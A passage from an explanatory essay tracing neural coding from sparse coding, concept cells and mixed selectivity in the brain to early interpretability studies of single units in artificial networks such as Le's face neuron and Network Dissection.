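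The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity spread over many coefficients. The constant λ sets the balance between them, and σ sets the scale. One of the functions they used was S(x) = log(1 + x²). Suppose σ is 1 and there are two coefficients. If their values are 2 and 0, the penalty is 1.6. If both are 1.41, the total squared activity is the same but the penalty is 2.2. The procedure therefore tends to represent an image with one strongly active element rather than two moderately active ones.

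Training alternates between two steps. For each image patch, the program keeps the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize the cost function. After every 100 patches, it adjusts the patterns slightly to lower the function's average value. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and used patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. The patterns became stable after about 400,000 patch presentations.

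Most of the resulting patterns were small bars and edges, each at a particular place, angle and scale. When Olshausen and Field mapped the elements' responses with spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cells, they got similar receptive fields. The match was only approximate, since the learned fields were about 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice for real simple cells.

Edges emerge because natural images are full of them, even though the function being minimized has no term for edges or angles. One oriented element can account for a stretch of edge that would take many round spots to reproduce, so using oriented elements keeps most coefficients near zero. On similar images, principal components analysis, a standard method that finds uncorrelated patterns capturing as much variation as possible, instead produced patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of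 them looked like no known receptive field.

Olshausen and Field's result offers a population-level explanation for single-neuron tuning: each element acquires its preferred angle because the whole set must represent images with few elements active at a time. It shows that sparseness is sufficient to produce such cells, but other principles might also produce them. They acknowledged that their method had not accounted for complex cells or for cells that prefer one direction of motion.

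*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) discussed codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers now train on activation vectors have the same arrangement.

### Cells for one actress

The strongest evidence for highly specialised cells came from people. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in eight patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures began, choosing the positions only by medical need. The electrodes lay in the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from 993 units there. Of these, 343 were single neurons and 650 were mixtures of several neurons that they could not separate.

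In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that produced a response, the researchers found three to eight more versions and showed them in a second session. A unit counted as responsive if its firing exceeded its baseline average by more than five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one units responded to different views of the same thing: 38 to a person, six to a building, five to an animal and two to a food. Eight of the 51 responded to two different things.

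One cell in the left hippocampus fired about five spikes for each of the seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but did not fire for any of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. The drawing and the name have almost nothing visual in common, so the cell cannot have been detecting a shape. In a third patient, who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, a multi-neuron unit responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a name as well as a picture.

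Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, calls these neurons concept cells. In 2005, he and his colleagues gave three reasons not to conclude that each one stands for a single concept: some units responded to more than one person or object, the sessions were too short to try more than a tiny fraction of possible pictures, and finding a picture that activated a cell in so little time suggests that many others would too.

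In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used the last of these reasons to estimate sparseness, the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. This fraction is one divided by the number of things the person knows for a grandmother cell, and about a half for a fully distributed code. Assuming at first that every value was equally likely, they used Bayes' rule to calculate which values best explained the responses of 1,425 units in 34 sessions, and found a range of 0.2 to 1 per cent.

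The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons. At a sparseness of 0.54 per cent, about 5 million of them respond to a typical picture, and at 0.23 per cent a little over 2 million. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, a sparseness of 0.54 per cent implies that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. Zimmer (2009) reported in *Discover* magazine the same research group's lower estimate of about a million neurons per picture and a few dozen pictures per neuron.

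A rough calculation shows why the group found the grandmother-cell reading implausible. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit stood for one of 10,000 objects, about one session in three would produce a responsive unit. The researchers found nearly eight per session. They had chosen pictures the patients knew well, which would raise the expected number, but probably not twentyfold. In 2008 Quian Quiroga's group called the code "sparse but not grandmother-cell".

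Waydo and colleagues considered their estimate an upper bound, because an electrode in the hippocampus picks up only a few of the 100 or more neurons within range, and the rest stay silent. Their model also assumed that all cells are equally sparse. It predicted about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice the number they found, but its prediction of how many pictures would produce a response was nearly correct. Fewer cells than expected were therefore responding, each to more pictures than expected.

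Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, used later data to show that the assumption that all cells are equally sparse fits very badly. Their best model for the hippocampus has two groups of cells, in which 7 per cent respond to 2.6 per cent of stimuli and 93 per cent respond to 0.1 per cent. The small group would produce about two thirds of all responses, so the cells that are easiest to study are not typical. The model fitted the hippocampus well but other parts of the medial temporal lobe less well.

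### Bowers and his critics

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that researchers had rejected grandmother cells too quickly. According to Quian Quiroga and Kreiman's *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), he challenged the usual arguments for distributed representations in psychology and argued that several single-cell studies he reviewed did not support such representations.

Bowers based much of his case on how localist models behave. In a localist model of reading, each word has its own unit, but the unit for *dog* also becomes partly active when the model sees *fog*. A physiologist who recorded from that unit would see responses to several words and might wrongly conclude that the code was distributed. On this view, a cell can stand for one thing even though other things also activate it, and the brain can keep many copies of the cell. If Bowers is right, concept cells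 that respond to several pictures are not evidence against grandmother cells.

David Plaut and James McClelland replied to Bowers in 2010. McClelland had co-written the 1986 chapter with Hinton and Rumelhart and had also helped build the best-known localist model of reading. He and Plaut argued that Bowers defined distributed codes too narrowly, and that because these codes can include very selective units, finding a selective cell does not favour a localist theory. They thought localist theories had a deeper problem in specifying what a localist unit means.

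Concept cells are hard to label. The Aniston cell did not fire when she appeared with Brad Pitt, so "Jennifer Aniston" is not quite the right label for it. Magyar and Collins point out that such a cell might represent a remembered episode that includes the person, and Waydo and colleagues suggest that it might signal how familiar or recent a picture is. If so, each cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

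In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues later argued that these neurons mostly do not encode sensory detail, so a full memory also needs cells in the neocortex. That fits Barlow's cardinal cells better than the idea of a single cell that stores everything about a grandmother.

Bowers and his critics disagree about whether a cell's weaker responses are part of the neural code. Recording what makes a cell fire cannot settle this, because both sides expect a cell to respond strongly to one thing and more weakly to others. Settling it requires knowing what downstream neurons do with the weaker responses, and nobody in this debate had that evidence.

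Quian Quiroga and Kreiman preferred to measure sparseness because localist and distributed codes lie on a continuum. For someone who knows 10,000 objects, a strict grandmother cell would respond to one of them, a sparseness of 0.01 per cent. Waydo's range starts at 0.2 per cent, 20 times that value, and its upper end is still 50 times sparser than a fully distributed code. The near-silent majority of cells in Magyar and Collins's model, with a sparseness of 0.1 per cent, are closer to grandmother cells but still respond to ten times as many objects.

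## Mixed selectivity, 2010 to 2020

Unlike concept cells, which respond to very few things, many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to several things at once, often in combinations that are hard to describe. The prefrontal cortex is a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and following rules. One cell there might respond most strongly to a particular picture only while a monkey is preparing for a particular kind of test, and stop doing so a second later.

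The single-cell method worked poorly for such responses. In *The role of posterior parietal cortex in multisensory decision-making*, Raposo (2015) describes how experimenters studying areas far from the senses often kept only the neurons that met a criterion, such as firing during a memory delay. They also sorted neurons into categories for a pie chart, or averaged a group as if its members differed only through noise. If one cell fires more for a picture in one context and its neighbour does the opposite, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

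Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell had only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. They concluded that many of the cells do more than one job, a property they call mixed selectivity. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that someone at a major meeting objected to the idea by accusing one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

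A neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends consistently on two or more statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables' separate effects, and nonlinear otherwise. Only nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout do something it could not do with cells that each respond to one variable.

### Two variables and four conditions

A mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath takes this as a sign that the fruit is safe. Tye and colleagues turn this into a task with two yes-or-no variables. Let A be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana. Let B be 1 if the fruit that the mouse then finds is a strawberry, and 0 if it is a banana. The mouse should eat if A and B match, and leave the fruit alone if exactly one of them is 1. Four imaginary cells might fire at these rates, in spikes per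 second:

| Cell | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure A | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Pure B | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Adding cell | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Conjunction cell | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The adding cell mixes linearly because A adds 10 spikes to its rate and B adds 5, regardless of the other variable. The conjunction cell mixes nonlinearly because its rate rises by 10 only when A and B occur together.

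Suppose a downstream neuron receives signals from the first three cells. Their firing rates place each condition at a point in three-dimensional space, but all four points lie on one plane, because the adding cell's rate always equals the pure A rate plus half the pure B rate, minus 2.5. More pure or adding cells would tilt or stretch the plane, but all four points would still lie on it.

Four conditions can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by A, by B, or by whether A and B match. A linear readout separates the points with a flat boundary. This boundary can divide them by A or by B, but not by whether A and B match, which is the split the mouse needs. For the same reason, no weighted sum could tell *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*.

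The conjunction cell solves the problem because "A or B, but not both" equals A + B − 2AB, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four conditions. A readout with a weight of +1 on each pure cell and −2 on the conjunction cell gives 0, 10, 10 and 0, so a threshold of 5 identifies the mismatches. Geometrically, the conjunction cell lifts one of the four points off the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron. The dimensionality of the responses, meaning the number of independent axes they span, rises from two to three. Any cell whose response is not a simple sum would do the same, even if its response were much messier.

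The benefit grows quickly with the number of variables. Three yes-or-no variables give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If every cell is pure or linear, a linear readout can make only seven of these splits: one for each variable, and four majority votes, such as "at least two of A, B and C". The share of splits that a linear readout can make is called the shattering dimensionality. With such cells, it falls from two in three with two variables to one in five with three. Reaching the maximum requires cells that mix the variables nonlinearly and in different combinations, since a thousand copies of the same conjunction cell would add only one dimension.

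Tye and colleagues trace the idea of mixed selectivity to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning network, whose original version had a middle layer of units with random connections to the inputs. Artificial neurons with several inputs almost unavoidably mix them, but it was harder to explain what the mixing is good for. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and others encountered this question in 2010 while designing model networks that follow changing rules, and in that work they first explicitly connected nonlinear mixing with dimensionality.

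### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, then looked for the same property in the brain by analysing the activity of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. Some blocks of trials tested recognition, and the monkey judged whether a new sequence matched the old one. Others tested recall, and the monkey picked out the two pictures by looking at them in the right order. Four possible first pictures, three possible second pictures and two kinds of test make 24 conditions.

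In one analysis, the researchers tested whether the population carries information about a variable even if no single cell is tuned to it. They altered each cell's data so that its average response no longer depended on, say, the kind of test, and they could still decode the kind of test from the population. To see how this is possible, suppose cell X fires for picture 1 during recognition and picture 2 during recall, while cell Y fires for picture 1 in both. Each cell's average rate is the same in the two tests. But if X and Y are both active or both silent, the test is recognition, and if only one is active, it is recall.

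The analysis shows that tuning curves for one variable at a time can miss information that the population contains, but not that a single downstream neuron could read it out. If no cell's average response differs between the tests, the average of any weighted sum of the cells does not differ either, so a single linear readout could not separate the tests perfectly. A decoder has to identify the combination of picture and test first.

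Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the number of ways a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups of any size. If the readout can perform 2ᵈ of them, the dimensionality is counted as d, so the maximum is 24. The mouse example has 16 sortings. Pure cells allow 14 of them, which gives d = 3.8, and with the conjunction cell all 16 are possible, which gives d = 4. Training a classifier on all 16.8 million sortings was impractical, so the researchers tested a sample and estimated the total. A sorting counted only if the readout also worked on trials it had not been trained on.

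A noisy population can fail this test even if its average responses span many dimensions. The estimated dimensionality rises as cells are added, and the recorded population was too small to show where it would level off. The researchers therefore enlarged the population by resampling, making additional neurons from each real one by relabelling the pictures. For example, a cell that preferred picture 1 followed by picture 2 was also used to make a cell that preferred picture 3 followed by picture 4. With the enlarged population, the estimate was close to the maximum that the task allowed.

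Resampling assumes that the four pictures are interchangeable to the cortex, so that each recorded cell probably has a counterpart with the same response pattern but with the pictures swapped. That is plausible for arbitrary pictures, but it makes the result partly an extrapolation. Pooling cells from different recording sessions also leaves out the noise that neighbouring cells share, and that noise can improve or worsen a readout.

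The comparison between correct trials and errors is more persuasive, because the same assumptions apply to both. When the monkeys made mistakes, the pictures they had seen could still be decoded from the prefrontal cells, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. But the dimensionality had collapsed. The nonlinear part of the responses had weakened, and a readout needs that part to turn the memory into the right action. The recordings cannot rule out that a lapse of attention caused both the collapse and the errors.

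Rigotti and colleagues recommended that researchers shift their focus from neurons with easily interpretable tuning to mixed cells, which were widely observed but rarely analysed. It was less clear how cells come to mix variables. The simplest theory is that each cell receives fixed, random connections from cells that represent the separate variables. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that this theory only partly explained the mixing recorded in a similar two-picture memory task. A random network matched the data better after a learning rule changed its connections.

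### Rat neurons without categories

Cells that mix variables can still fall into types. For example, one type might combine choice with sound and another choice with vision, and an experimenter could then label each cell by the variables it combines. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) tested for such types in the rat's posterior parietal cortex, which receives input from several senses.

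The rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or received both for one second, and judged whether the events came faster or slower than a fixed rate. They answered by moving to one of two ports. The researchers recorded from five trained rats and measured how strongly each neuron's firing depended on the rat's choice and on whether the evidence was sound or light. Raposo reports that over a third of neurons had a significant choice preference shortly before the rat moved, and a third had a significant preference for one of the senses. Cells that carried only one of the two signals were rare.

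The two preferences were almost unrelated across 268 neurons, with a correlation of 0.07. That does not rule out types, since cells arranged in an X shape or in symmetrical clusters would also show no correlation. To test for clusters, the researchers treated each neuron's set of response features as a direction and measured the angle to the neuron with the most similar direction. If neurons came in types, most would have a very close neighbour. The angles looked like those of randomly scattered directions, and the cells' time courses showed no evidence of types either. Some later experiments with other tasks and areas did find clusters.

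The mixing in these rats was mainly linear, and the nonlinear part was smaller and more variable than in Rigotti's monkeys. Linear mixing leaves the responses on the flat plane of the mouse example, so Rigotti's argument for mixed cells doesn't explain why the rat's parietal cortex has them. Raposo's explanation is that if variables are scattered at random across cells, almost any large group of cells contains all of them, and the brain needs no precise wiring between particular cells and their targets. Researchers disagree on how common linear mixing is. A 2022 review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, states that it has been found only marginally in recordings, which is hard to reconcile with the rat data.

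The same project shows that decodable information may go unused. Raposo and colleagues silenced the parietal cortex in four rats, two with a drug and two with a genetic method that makes cells respond to an otherwise inactive compound. Decisions about flashes became less accurate, significantly so in three of the four rats, but decisions about clicks did not become less accurate in any of them. Yet the activity of parietal cells predicted the rats' choices about clicks roughly as strongly as their choices about flashes.

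### Choosing by context

Raposo and colleagues also found that the parietal population used different dimensions while the rat was deciding and while it was moving. Others had already begun to treat this kind of change over time as the main thing to explain. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, two macaques watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. The fixation point indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the macaques answered with an eye movement to one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers in the two contexts.

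The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 mixtures of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. Individual cells responded to combinations of choice, context, motion and colour. The researchers looked for four directions in the population's activity, one for each variable, instead of interpreting the cells one by one. They reduced the data to the 12 patterns that captured most of the variation, then used regression to find the direction in the space of those patterns that best followed each variable. These directions are an early example from neuroscience of the feature directions that interpretability researchers later looked for in language models.

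The motion signal persisted in the prefrontal cortex while the monkey was judging colour. Under the leading theory at the time, it should have nearly disappeared, because the brain would filter out irrelevant information before it reached the prefrontal cortex. In one monkey, strong motion that the animal was ignoring moved population activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion that it was using, although the ignored motion had almost no effect on its choices. The choice, motion and colour directions stayed the same in both contexts.

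To explain how the same input could matter in one context and not in the other, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, in which units feed back to one another, on a similar task without specifying how to solve it. The trained network's stable states form a line, and the position along the line represents the evidence so far. A burst of motion evidence pushes the network's state off the line, and the connections between units then bring it back. In the motion context, the state returns to a point further along the line, so the network adds the new evidence to what it has accumulated. In the colour context, the state returns to about where it started. Both the line and the way the state returns to it depend on many units together.

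Mante's account of flexible behaviour differs from Rigotti's. In the mouse example, a nonlinear cell lets a weighted sum give the right answer at a single moment. In Mante's network, the nonlinearity is in how the whole population's activity changes over time. If context had changed the direction of the motion or choice signals, single cells would have shown complex nonlinear interactions between context and the other variables. Mante and colleagues found little evidence of such interactions, though they recorded from a different part of the prefrontal cortex and used a different task.

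The colour signals in their second monkey were ambiguous and might have fitted the filtering theory. Most of the units came from separate sessions, so the population's path through the space is a reconstruction from averages. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, confirmed with a new method that the prefrontal cortex represents both relevant and irrelevant evidence, along with context and the decision. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to prefrontal recordings and found two that performed equally well. In one, context changes the interactions within the prefrontal cortex, and in the other it subtly changes the inputs. A description of the population can therefore be accurate without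 showing how the circuit works.

### Separation against generalisation

Mixing variables lets a readout compute many functions of them, but a highly mixed code makes it harder to apply what has been learned in one situation to another. This is one reason the brain might keep variables separate.

The mouse example can show this if the conjunction cell's response strength varies. After rescaling, each pure cell gives 0 or 1, and the conjunction cell gives k when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. A downstream neuron learns to detect A from cases where B is always present, and puts its boundary halfway between the two patterns it has seen. We can then test whether it also recognises A when B is absent.

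If k is 2, A and B together produce the pattern (1, 1, 2), and B alone produces (0, 1, 0). The readout gives the pure A cell a weight of 1 and the conjunction cell a weight of 2, so the patterns score 5 and 0, and the threshold is 2.5. When A appears without B, the conjunction cell is silent and the score is only 1, so the readout fails to detect A. If k is 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.625, so A alone still scores 1, well above the threshold.

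| Strength of conjunction cell (k) | Gap available for the "match" split | Does the A readout transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (split impossible) | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.41 | Borderline |
| 2 | 0.58 | No |

The gap is the distance between the two groups of points that the readout must separate. For comparison, the gap for the split by A is 1 without a conjunction cell. A weak conjunction cell preserves transfer but leaves a narrow gap for the match split, so a little noise in the pure cells could push a point across the boundary. A strong one widens the gap but ruins transfer. At intermediate strengths, a readout can transfer and tolerate noise reasonably well.

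Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*, studied a related conflict in model cells with random connections. Here generalisation had the narrower meaning of giving the same response to noisy versions of the same input. A code that separates similar inputs may also separate noisy copies of one input, and so amplify the noise. In their model, the balance between discrimination and generalisation depended on the fraction of inputs to which each cell responds. The best fraction varied with the task but was close to 10 per cent in all the realistic cases they analysed.

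However, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) calculated in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that nonlinear mixing often produces far fewer decoding errors from noise than pure selectivity does for the same number of spikes. Suppose a code uses 20 spikes to represent one of two shapes in one of two colours. In a pure code, a shape cell fires 10 spikes and a colour cell fires 10. In a mixed code, each of the four combinations has its own cell, which fires all 20. If the colour changes, 10 spikes move from one cell to another in the pure code, and 20 move in the mixed code. If the variance of each cell's spike count equals its mean, the two patterns are about 1.4 times as far apart relative to the noise in the mixed code as in the pure code.

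But the mixed code needs many more cells than a pure code, 100,000 instead of 50 for five features of ten values each. The mixed code also doesn't capture similarity, since a red square and a red circle activate entirely different cells. These results are compatible with Barak's, because Johnston and colleagues considered noise in the mixed cells' own output, whereas Barak and colleagues considered variation in the input those cells receive.

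The brain might also avoid part of the conflict by using the two kinds of code at different times. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a 2024 study of the primate prefrontal cortex, used a task of judging whether two numbers were the same or different. Like the mouse's choice, this judgment depends on a match, so it cannot come from adding up separate effects. Early on, the cells represented the numbers precisely and together with details such as their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the particular numbers, and a decoder trained on some pairs could read it for new pairs.

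### Measuring both properties at once

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, measured separation and generalisation in the same recordings. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures and had to hold or release a button. The correct response to each picture, and whether it earned a reward, depended on which of two contexts applied. The context switched from time to time without a signal, so the monkey had to infer it from recent events. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. A few of these divisions correspond to something meaningful, such as the context, the response or the outcome, but most are arbitrary.

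They measured separation by shattering dimensionality, defined here as the average accuracy of a linear readout across all 35 splits. The readout was trained on some trials of every condition and tested on other trials of the same conditions.

To measure generalisation, they tested the readout on conditions left out of its training. To test whether context was abstract, for example, they could train the readout on three of the pictures in each context and test it on the fourth. They called its accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance, and counted a variable as abstract if this accuracy was well above chance. A readout can pass the ordinary test and fail this one. If each of the eight conditions produced its own random pattern across many cells, a readout could learn all 35 splits, but training it to identify context from three pictures would not help it do so for the fourth.

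Pure cells for context, response and outcome would have the opposite profile. The eight conditions would form the corners of a box, with each variable along its own axis. Generalisation would be perfect for all three variables, but a readout could make only seven of the 35 splits, as calculated earlier.

Bernardi and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus each represented several variables in an abstract form at once, while a linear readout could still split the conditions in many other ways. Artificial networks they trained on a simulated task did the same. The activity patterns for the different conditions probably form the corners of a slightly distorted box. Opposite sides are still nearly parallel, so a readout trained on one side also works on the other, but the distortion adds the extra dimensions that arbitrary splits require. This corresponds to the row with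 k = 0.5 in the table above. The geometry also changed with trial events and with the animals' performance.

These measurements make it harder to describe a population as simply high- or low-dimensional, and they help explain how a code might serve both purposes. But most of the 35 splits have no use in the monkey's task, and the recordings don't show that any downstream cell makes them.

### How much a population can mix

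By 2024, several of the researchers who had promoted mixed selectivity were also stressing its drawbacks. Tye and colleagues argue that it makes the brain flexible but prevents it from using regularities in the world to generalise to new situations. They say that linear mixing supports abstraction, while nonlinear mixing helps the brain handle complexity. They acknowledge that specialised cells have advantages, such as clearer signals and lower energy use, and say these cells are found mainly where information enters the sensory systems and where commands leave the motor systems.

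They also calculated that no brain could mix every variable. With V yes-or-no variables there are 2ⱽ conditions, and a code with the maximum dimensionality needs about that many mixed cells. Laboratory tasks usually involve only a few variables, so the problem does not arise. With 20 variables, the brain would need over a million cells. If the variables belonged to two separate tasks with ten each, it would need only about 1,024 cells for each task, or 2,048 altogether.

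The saving depends on some way of selecting the variables that matter at the moment. Tye and colleagues suggest that rhythmic electrical activity could do this by making some groups of cells easier to excite than others, and that chemicals such as dopamine could do the same for cells with the right receptors. They cite evidence that both affect how information moves between brain areas, but it is still a hypothesis that these mechanisms control which variables the cells mix.

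They describe mixed selectivity as ubiquitous across species and functions. How many cells count as mixed depends partly on which variables the experimenter lists. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to both written and spoken praise. It has mixed selectivity if these are two variables, but it is a pure "praise" cell if the variable is the total amount of praise. Similarly, the conjunction cell in the mouse example mixes breath and fruit nonlinearly, but an experimenter who listed "safe strawberry" as a variable would call it a specialised detector.

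## Interpretability's search for meaningful neurons, 2012 to 2021

While Rigotti, Mante and others were moving neuroscience from single cells to populations, researchers studying artificial networks began as physiologists had, by asking what each neuron detects. They found artificial neurons, often called units, for faces, cats, lamps and the sentiment of a film review. From 2013, other researchers reported results that made such descriptions of units harder to trust.

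### Faces and cats from unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues, inspired by the grandmother cell, wanted to know whether a neuron selective for faces could arise without labels showing which images contain a face. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 computers. They trained it only to reproduce its input, with a penalty that favoured sparse activity, an idea that goes back to Olshausen and Field.

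They then showed the network 37,000 new images, of which 13,026 were faces, and measured how well a simple threshold on each neuron's activity separated the faces from the rest. The best neuron was right 81.7 per cent of the time. The best neurons for cats and for human bodies reached about 75 and 77 per cent.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that always answers "no face", which would be right 64.8 per cent of the time. The face neuron made about half as many errors as that program would. Le's group also chose the best neuron using the same images they scored it on, which could have inflated its accuracy. But the same selection gave only 67 per cent in an untrained copy of the network, and 74 per cent for the best of 100,000 simple filters. When they removed frames with faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, so its selectivity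 depended on having seen faces.

The experiment showed that a single unit can become selective for a category without labeled training data. It is weak evidence about neurons in general, because Le's group searched the whole network for the best unit, and the sparsity penalty may have helped concentrate the information in single units.

### Two ways to find what a neuron prefers

Le's group checked the face neuron with the two methods that most later work relied on. They ran a large collection of inputs through the network and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most, known as its top-activating examples. They also synthesised an input to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, a method called activation maximisation or feature visualisation.

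For a neuron that only computes a weighted sum, we can work out the synthesised input by hand. Suppose the neuron takes two pixels, x and y, and outputs 3x + 4y. Doubling the brightness doubles the output, so there is no best image unless we limit the overall brightness, for example by requiring x² + y² = 1. The best image is then x = 0.6 and y = 0.8, which gives an output of 5 and has pixel values in the same ratio as the neuron's weights.

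Neurons deep inside a network have no such formula, so the program starts from an image and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's output. It then shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the output, scales the image back to the allowed brightness, and repeats.

The two methods can disagree. If the collection contains only images with one bright pixel, the neuron above responds most to the image where y is bright, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron ignores x. Le's group noted that top examples may reflect noise, and that the step-by-step search can get stuck on an image that activates the neuron more than similar images do but is not the best overall.

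Both methods resemble Hubel and Wiesel's search for a cell's preferred stimulus. The computer can test every unit, including quiet ones that an electrode would miss, on the same images, and it can calculate an optimal stimulus instead of finding one by trial and error. But like the physiologists' search, both methods describe a neuron only by what activates it most strongly.

Synthesised images are also problematic because, as *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) observes, they usually blend several different things. It quotes an article on feature visualisation from the same year by Chris Olah and two colleagues, who found many of the images to be "strange mixtures of ideas" and took this as a hint that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

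### Random directions

The first direct challenge came soon after the cat neuron. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out that anyone who inspects neurons one by one assumes that the neuron axes are better to inspect than other directions. They tested this by comparing individual neurons with random directions. For each random direction, they scored images by a randomly weighted sum of the neurons' activities, then looked at the highest-scoring images.

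Szegedy's group compared the images that most activated a single unit with those that most activated a random direction in activation space. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an image classifier. The top images for a single unit had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and so did the top images for a random direction. The group concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that the neuron axes are no better for inspecting it than random directions.

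If that is right, Le's method of finding meaningful neurons proves very little, since a researcher would also find meanings in arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The experiment's measurement was weak, however, because Szegedy's group judged the images by eye, with no scores and no randomly chosen images for comparison.

### Labelling units in bulk

Over the next few years, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began counting meaningful neurons instead of presenting single striking examples. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels did not identify the objects in the photographs.

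Zhou's group took part of their method from physiology. Keiji Tanaka had studied cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex by simplifying the images that activated them. Zhou's group removed objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one that least affected the network's answer, until the network misidentified the scene. In 87 per cent of bedroom photographs, the bed was among the objects left.

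"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" tested what individual units respond to by taking the images that activated each unit most, covering a small patch of each image at about 5,000 positions, and recording where this changed the unit's activity. Those positions map the unit's receptive field, much as Hubel and Wiesel's spots of light did for neurons. Paid workers then looked at the relevant parts of the unit's top 60 images, named what those parts had in common and marked any that did not fit.

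Of the 256 units in the last layer examined this way, 141 detected objects and 115 did not. Fifteen units detected buildings and six detected lamps, but each lamp unit detected only a particular type, so no single unit stood for "lamp". The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguished one scene from another (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

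The same laboratory then automated the labelling. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared their procedure to the one neuroscientists use, citing the recordings by Quian Quiroga and his colleagues. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For every unit they marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5 per cent across the whole collection. The unit's score for a concept is the overlap between the two sets of pixels:

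score = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one set)

Bau's group counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both, the score is 200/3,800, or 0.053. The unit counts as a detector even though four fifths of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept. Bau's group reported that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

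In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by other people. These figures cover only the 194 of the layer's 256 units that people could interpret.

### The rotation test

Bau's group used this score to make Szegedy's comparison quantitative. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The same operation turned neurons A and C into a sum and a difference in the first section. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it.

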